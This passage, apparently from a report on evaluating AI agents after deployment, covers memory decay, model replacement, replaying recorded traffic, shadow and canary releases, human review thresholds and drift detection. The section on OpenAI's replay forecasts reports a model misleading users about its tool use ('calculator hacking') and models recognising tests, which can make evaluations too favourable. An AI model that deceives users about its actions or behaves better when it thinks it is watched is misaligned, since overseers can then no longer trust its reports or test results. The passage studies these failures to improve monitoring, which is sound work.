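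Facts can also disappear suddenly. In the rewritten summary, VelvetEssence was present at all six checks up to session 30 and missing from session 35 onwards. The summary had grown and the entry had moved towards the end, where the harness cut off text beyond the word limit. A 30-session test would not have detected the loss. In a notebook kept by GPT-4o-mini, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

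Questions about a fact's history were harder still. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna complete histories of 200 sessions. As the number of versions of a fact rose from 6 to 30, the model's accuracy in identifying the current version fell from 94% to 83%, while its accuracy in counting the versions fell from 92% to 6%. An operator that needs such answers, for instance to reconstruct past decisions, would do better to record every change in a database.

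### Finding the stage that failed

The same wrong answer can have different causes, so Zhu and colleagues repeat each question under three conditions:

1. The agent uses its own memory and its own search.
2. The harness replaces the search with a perfect one, which returns every stored entry that contains the right answer or a competing one.
3. The harness supplies the relevant passages of the original conversations instead of the stored entries.

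If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the shares of correct answers under the three conditions, then

search error = A₂ − A₁

storage error = A₃ − A₂

reading error = 1 − A₃

and the three errors add up to 1 − A₁, the total share of wrong answers.

One question was which bank works with the user's budgeting app. The answer is ZephyrBank, but six of seven memory systems named StarlingBank, which works with another person's app (Alex's). Three of the six answered correctly when given a perfect search. The other three needed the original conversation; better search would not have helped them because they had not stored the link between the user's app and ZephyrBank.

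An operator can use this method only for questions with a known answer, and only while the operator still has the original conversations. The method also doesn't measure how fast a real memory ages, since 50 sessions could cover a week or several years. The facts are invented, and most questions ask directly for a name or a number. When the researchers turned the questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist", accuracy fell. They say the next step is to use records from deployed agents.

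### A one-month test and the long-run level

A simple model with invented rates shows why the length of a test matters. Suppose an agent starts with correct notes. Each month, 2% of the valid notes go stale, and the agent corrects 10% of the notes that were already stale. If s_t is the stale share after t months, then

s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.02 × (1 − s_t) − 0.10 × s_t = 0.02 + 0.88 × s_t

The share stops rising when as many notes go stale as the agent corrects, which happens at 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. On the way there,

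s_t = 16.7% × (1 − 0.88ᵗ)

After one month the stale share is 2%, so a one-month test understates the eventual share more than eightfold. Linear extrapolation from the first month is also inaccurate, since it gives 24% after one year and an impossible 120% after five.

The long-run level of stale notes depends heavily on the correction rate, which a one-month test can't measure. Of 1,000 notes, 20 go stale in the first month, but the agent has no chance to correct them until the second, when it corrects about two. The table assumes 2% of notes go stale each month and varies the correction rate.

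| Stale notes corrected each month | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 22% | 70% |
| 5% | 2% | 17% | 28% |
| 10% | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 20% | 2% | 9% | 9% |

The model also gives every stale note the same chance of correction, which is doubtful. In *ReScopeBench*, agents recorded most of the replacement content within four tasks, but those tasks repeatedly required the facts that had changed. Suppose instead that each month the agent corrects 50% of the stale notes in the half it uses regularly and only 1% of those in the other half. The stale share then approaches 4% in the first half and 67% in the second, or 35% overall. Applying the average correction rate of 25.5% to all notes would give 7%. The rarely used notes cause problems less often, but some may be important, such as the procedure for the annual accounts.

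Changes may also come in bursts. If a merger makes 30% of the valid notes stale at once, the share of stale notes jumps from 17% to 42%, and half of that increase remains five months later.

As more of an agent's notes become outdated, a good policy can become a bad one. By the rule given earlier, trusting a note is better than checking it as long as the chance that it is outdated stays below c / (f + c). If c is 1 for a check and f is 9 for a failed attempt, the limit is 10%. A developer who tuned the agent during a one-month test would rightly have it trust its notes, but from the eighth month on, checking would be better.

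### Replacing the model

A service that runs for five years will probably outlast several models. The first *τ-bench* agent ran on GPT-4o in 2024, and two years later Zhu and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Luna. The operator can pass notes, written procedures, company policy and tool connections to the new model because they are stored outside the old one, but it can't transfer the habits the old model learned in training. If the operator had retrained the old model on its own software, as Xue and colleagues did with office programs, it would have to repeat that work for the new one.

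A successor model can receive notes intact and still lose them later. At session 30 of its maintenance test, *AgingBench* replaced the model that maintains the memory, while a control run kept the old model. The table shows the share of stored facts lost by session 50 after the replacement, minus the share lost in the control run, in percentage points. A negative number means that fewer facts were lost with the new model.

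| Replacement | Notebook | Rewritten summary | Latest session plus summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini by GPT-6 Luna | −21 | −3 | +7 |
| GPT-6 Luna by GPT-4o-mini | +18 | +24 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 by Haiku 5.5 | −1 | +22 | +64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 by Haiku 4.5 | 0 | −5 | −4 |

The largest loss came from upgrading Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, which condenses old sessions much more drastically. When each model ran the last memory system from the start, Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts and Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. Results varied widely between histories, so the small differences in the table mean little. Systems that search a complete record lost nothing, as expected, because they never delete anything.

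In all of these runs, the model that read the memory and answered the questions stayed the same. A real replacement usually changes that model too. The *SCLATE* results give some idea of the combined effect. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness with no memory, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 43.9% on *MetaClaw*, slightly better than Claude Haiku 4.5 at 40.2%. With the memory system Mem0 added, Sonnet 5 scored 57.5%, much worse than Haiku 4.5 at 69.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a 12-point gap is reason enough to test a new model with the memory system it will use.

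An operator can adapt the control run from *AgingBench* for this purpose. The operator would give the old and new models identical copies of the accumulated notes, run both on the same tasks, and then compare their scores and notes. Much of the earlier testing should also be repeated, because models in the experiments described above differed in how they recovered from tool errors, obeyed unusual rules and treated several users.

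The models used for testing get replaced as well. As the comparisons of simulated users showed, the model behind the simulated customer affects the agent's success rate. If the simulated customer and the agent change in the same month, the operator can't tell which caused a drop in the score. To correct for the change of simulated customer, the operator can test one unchanged agent with the old and new versions while both are still available.

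Replacing the model also limits how low a failure rate an operating record can establish. An agent that handles 500 tasks a day completes 182,500 in a year. If none of them fails, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.6 in 100,000. After a replacement, the old record is still some evidence about the harness and the tools, but the count of failure-free tasks for the model restarts at zero. A company that handles this many tasks and changes models every year will therefore never reach the 300,000 failure-free tasks needed to show that any one model's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000.

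## Evidence gathered during deployment

A company that has to decide this month whether to release an agent can't wait for a multi-year operating record, but it can move from a simulated shop to all its customers in stages. It can test the agent on recorded requests, then on live requests that a person answers, then on a small share of customers, and it can keep monitoring after the full release. At each stage the evidence is closer to real use, but a failure does more harm.

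### Replaying recorded traffic

Suppose the shop wants to replace its agent with a new version and has recordings of last month's conversations. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways of replaying them. The simplest is a read-only walkthrough, which reruns nothing and so can't test a new version. In a mock replay, the new model receives the recorded tool results, and the developer compares its conclusions with the old ones. In a live replay, the software carries out the original plan on current systems, and the results can differ because the world has changed.

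A mock replay uses real requests and can't damage anything, but it works only while the new agent makes the same calls as the old one. If the old agent looked up a customer by email and the new one tries the name and postcode, the recording contains no response to that call. Calling a live system would return a result, but might also issue a second refund. *FIRE* (2026) describes a platform that tests software changes with replayed production traffic. Its operators can isolate some connected services but only monitor others, and they sometimes have to limit how much of the system the traffic can reach.

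Recordings also omit work that was rejected before it entered the queue, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. If the shop's website has always sent business customers to a telephone line, a replay can't show how the agent would serve them. Sending tasks to a different model can also change what people ask for and how reviewers behave, and a replay can't fully capture those changes.

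### OpenAI's forecasts and what followed

OpenAI has used recorded conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. A grading model checked these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of responses showing each kind was the forecast of its rate after release. The same grading model later checked real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

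When the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the faults that OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts also covered, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. Across 60 combinations of fault and release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation probably overstates the method's accuracy, because a forecast can correlate well just by separating common faults from rare ones.

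A harder baseline to beat assumes that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay beat this baseline on 11 of the 20 faults, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The replay did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline on 8 of those 11 faults.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the production software. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated the software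 after the model's release, so the forecasts were not quite made in advance.

Agents are harder to replay than chats, because one session can include hundreds of tool calls that depend on outside files and services. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the researchers had a language model simulate the tool results. A judge model at first mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions this way gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones, but this is an easier test than forecasting a new model's behaviour.

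Replay also misses very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour.

Real conversations have a further advantage. Models can often recognise a test, and if they behave better when they do, the results will be too favourable. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test, but only 5.38% of real conversations, mainly because of cues such as exam-style questions. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly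 and unprompted that it was in a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, both measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

### Running beside a person

In shadow mode, the agent receives live requests and proposes actions, but a person does the work and the harness carries out none of the proposals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for the control of communication networks, where existing software rather than a person stays in charge. It scores each proposal by

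Δ = Ĉ(s, a_agent) − Ĉ(s, a_current)

where s is the situation and Ĉ estimates the cost of an action. A positive Δ means that the agent's proposal looks riskier than what was really done. The advice is to continue until the score is stable across different conditions, such as changing traffic and failed links. For the shop, these might include a sale, a payment outage and the week after a rule change.

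Shadow mode tests the agent on current requests, rules and tools without exposing customers to its mistakes. But it tests single decisions better than whole conversations, because it doesn't reveal what the agent's actions would have led to. Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp. The agent would have asked for the order number, but the human colleague handling the request offers a discount instead. The customer replies to that offer, so the agent must base its next proposal on a different conversation from the one its own question would have started.

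Agreement with a person doesn't prove the agent was right. If a colleague forgets a new 14-day return period and the agent makes the same mistake, they agree but are both wrong. When they disagree, somebody has to work out who was right.

### Release to a few users

A canary release lets a new version of the agent act for a small share of customers. If the company randomly assigns customers to the old or the new version, the release is also an A/B test, and the company can attribute a difference in results to the new version.

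*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests at the digital bank Nubank. The researchers work for Nubank and Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator they used. They first used simulated customers and tools to screen agents for handling bank-card requests, then tried the chosen agents on real customers. The main measure was the self-service rate, the share of sessions in which customers completed their case without asking for a person.

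A new agent with wider duties raised this rate by 4.90 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 5.71). Later, replacing the agent's model with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B raised the rate by another 8.82 points, with no clear change in customer satisfaction. In simulation, the Qwen model had failed 35.2% of the checks on retrieving information, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The team revised the Qwen model's prompt before the live test.

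These live results are much stronger evidence than the simulator's record. Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74 across four earlier versions, but with so few versions, unrelated scores would reach that level about one time in eight. The simulated tools also never used the bank's systems, so only live use could reveal problems with delays, saved state or side effects. Even the live measure is incomplete, because a customer can finish without asking for help even though the bank has sent the card to the wrong address.

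A small release also provides a small sample. If an agent gets 1% of a service's 500 daily tasks, it completes 150 in a month. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 2% after a month without failures. Evidence about interactions between users is even scarcer. One hundred users out of 10,000 form only about 0.01% of the possible pairs, so the release would rarely reveal conflicts such as two agents booking the same last seat.

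### Agents that work under restrictions

Many companies restrict their agents even after release. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 development teams in 2025. Their main survey figures come from 86 respondents whose systems were in production or pilot use, not all of whom answered every question.

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 60 respondents reported how long their agents worked alone, and 68% of them said they took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human evaluation. Pan and colleagues interpret this as primary reliance on people, but respondents could name several methods, and 52% used a language model as a judge. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and advise against treating the percentages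 as fixed estimates for all agents.

The interviews describe other restrictions. One team's agent could read production systems but not change them, and it wrote bug reports for engineers. Another agent suggested repairs that engineers then carried out. Some companies released agents to their own employees first, because errors did less harm there and experts were nearby.

A good record under such restrictions is weak evidence of how the same agent would perform with more freedom. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time and any uncorrected error makes the task fail. Without correction, the agent would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. A person who checks the work every ten steps can correct errors before they build up, so the restricted agent may complete nearly all its long tasks. The record also contains no evidence about actions the agent couldn't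 take. For example, an agent with read-only access can't delete customer data, so its record would show no such deletions even if the agent were careless.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions in a simulated computer-parts shop, where agents could make unlimited tool calls and had no human help. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 tasks. The researchers conclude that the limits in production reflect real weaknesses. However, the 40% is not an estimate for agents now in use, because the tasks are not a sample of what deployed agents do and the models date from 2025.

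### Choosing which cases a person checks

A company can also let the agent finish its work and have people check only the doubtful cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests such systems on 750 audits of hospital records. In one audit, the agent has to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and states its confidence as a percentage. Cases below a confidence threshold go to a clinician.

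Let c be the share of cases that the system accepts without review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the share of reviewed cases that people resolve correctly. The reliability of the combined system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers choose and test the threshold in four steps:

1. They run the agent on all the cases and divide these at random into two halves of 375.
2. On the first half, they find the threshold that sends the fewest cases to people while keeping the estimated reliability at least five points above the target.
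3. They fix this threshold and apply it to the second half.
4. The system qualifies only if the one-sided 95% lower bound on its reliability reaches the target.

The table shows four of the 16 systems with a target of 76%. The first column of figures comes from the first half of the cases, and the other columns come from the second half.

| Agent | Correct without review | Sent to people | Combined reliability | Lower bound | Qualifies |
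|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate on their own, but Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence better separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2 was the most accurate of the four on its own, but it failed because its threshold sent few cases to people and left its reliability barely above the target, with no room for statistical uncertainty.

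No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assume that people resolve 90% of them correctly, and GPT-5.6-Luna would no longer qualify if the true figure were below 89.0%. Reviewers may well do worse on these cases than on average ones, because the agent sends them the hardest ones. The target is also modest, and with a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people.

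Real reviewers also take shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. The EU AI Act requires people to retain meaningful control over high-risk systems, but Dhanorkar and colleagues object that such rules assume oversight is feasible but don't specify what it looks like in practice.

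A qualification applies only to the version of the agent and the kind of cases tested. If the company changes only the target or the assumed cost of review, it can recalculate from the stored runs. A material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases requires new runs. Chatrath and colleagues do not say how a company should detect that the cases have changed.

### How long a decline goes unnoticed

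Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks and a change in the environment cuts this to 85%. Reviewers check a random sample of ten tasks a day. The company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall. If p₀ is the old success rate and p₁ the new one, the number of labelled outcomes it needs is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

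The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. For a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85%, n is about 250 tasks, which take 25 days. The company would raise an alarm if 217 or fewer of the 250 tasks succeeded.

| Success falls from 90% to | Labelled outcomes needed | Days at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 | 147 |
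| 85% | 250 | 25 |
| 80% | 69 | 7 |

If the agent handles 500 tasks a day, it handles 12,500 in those 25 days and fails on about 625 more than it would have before the change. The delay can be longer if performance falls halfway through a batch of 250, because that batch then has only about a 40% chance of raising the alarm. Since a year contains more than 14 batches, an agent that never gets worse still has about an even chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

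This calculation treats the 90% as known and stable. If the company must estimate the success rate both before and after the change, it needs about 540 outcomes from each period. Rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

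Dividing the outcomes by type of request can reveal some declines much sooner. Suppose the whole fall comes from one type that makes up 10% of requests, and its success rate has dropped from 90% to 40%. If the company reviewed six requests of this type, about six days' worth, and raised an alarm at three or fewer successes, it would have an 82% chance of noticing the drop. However, checking many types separately produces more false alarms.

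### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The figure of 25 days holds only if reviewers can judge each task on the day the agent completes it. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed builds an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. The team learns of the agent's mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, noticing the fall takes 55 days instead of 25. By then the company may have already replaced the model that triggered the alarm.

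Companies never learn the outcomes of many tasks their agents handle. In Nubank's first live test, the self-service rate was based on about 27,800 observations but the satisfaction score on only about 2,000. Customers who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and a customer who overlooks a wrong refund won't complain about it. If a company learns the outcome of 60% of its tasks, and 90% of those succeeded, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 54%, if all the others failed, to 94%, if they all succeeded. More tasks won't narrow this range if the share of unknown outcomes stays the same.

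Reviewing only low-confidence outputs also misses faults that make the agent confidently wrong. Two of the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues therefore have experts check a random sample of confident outputs as well as the low-confidence ones.

The company has to weight the two groups correctly. Suppose that experts review all 100 of a day's low-confidence tasks and find that 70% succeeded, and that they also review ten of the 400 confident ones each day, of which 95% succeed over time. Pooling all the reviewed tasks gives a success rate of about 72%. Weighting each group by its share of the work gives

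0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 95% = 90%
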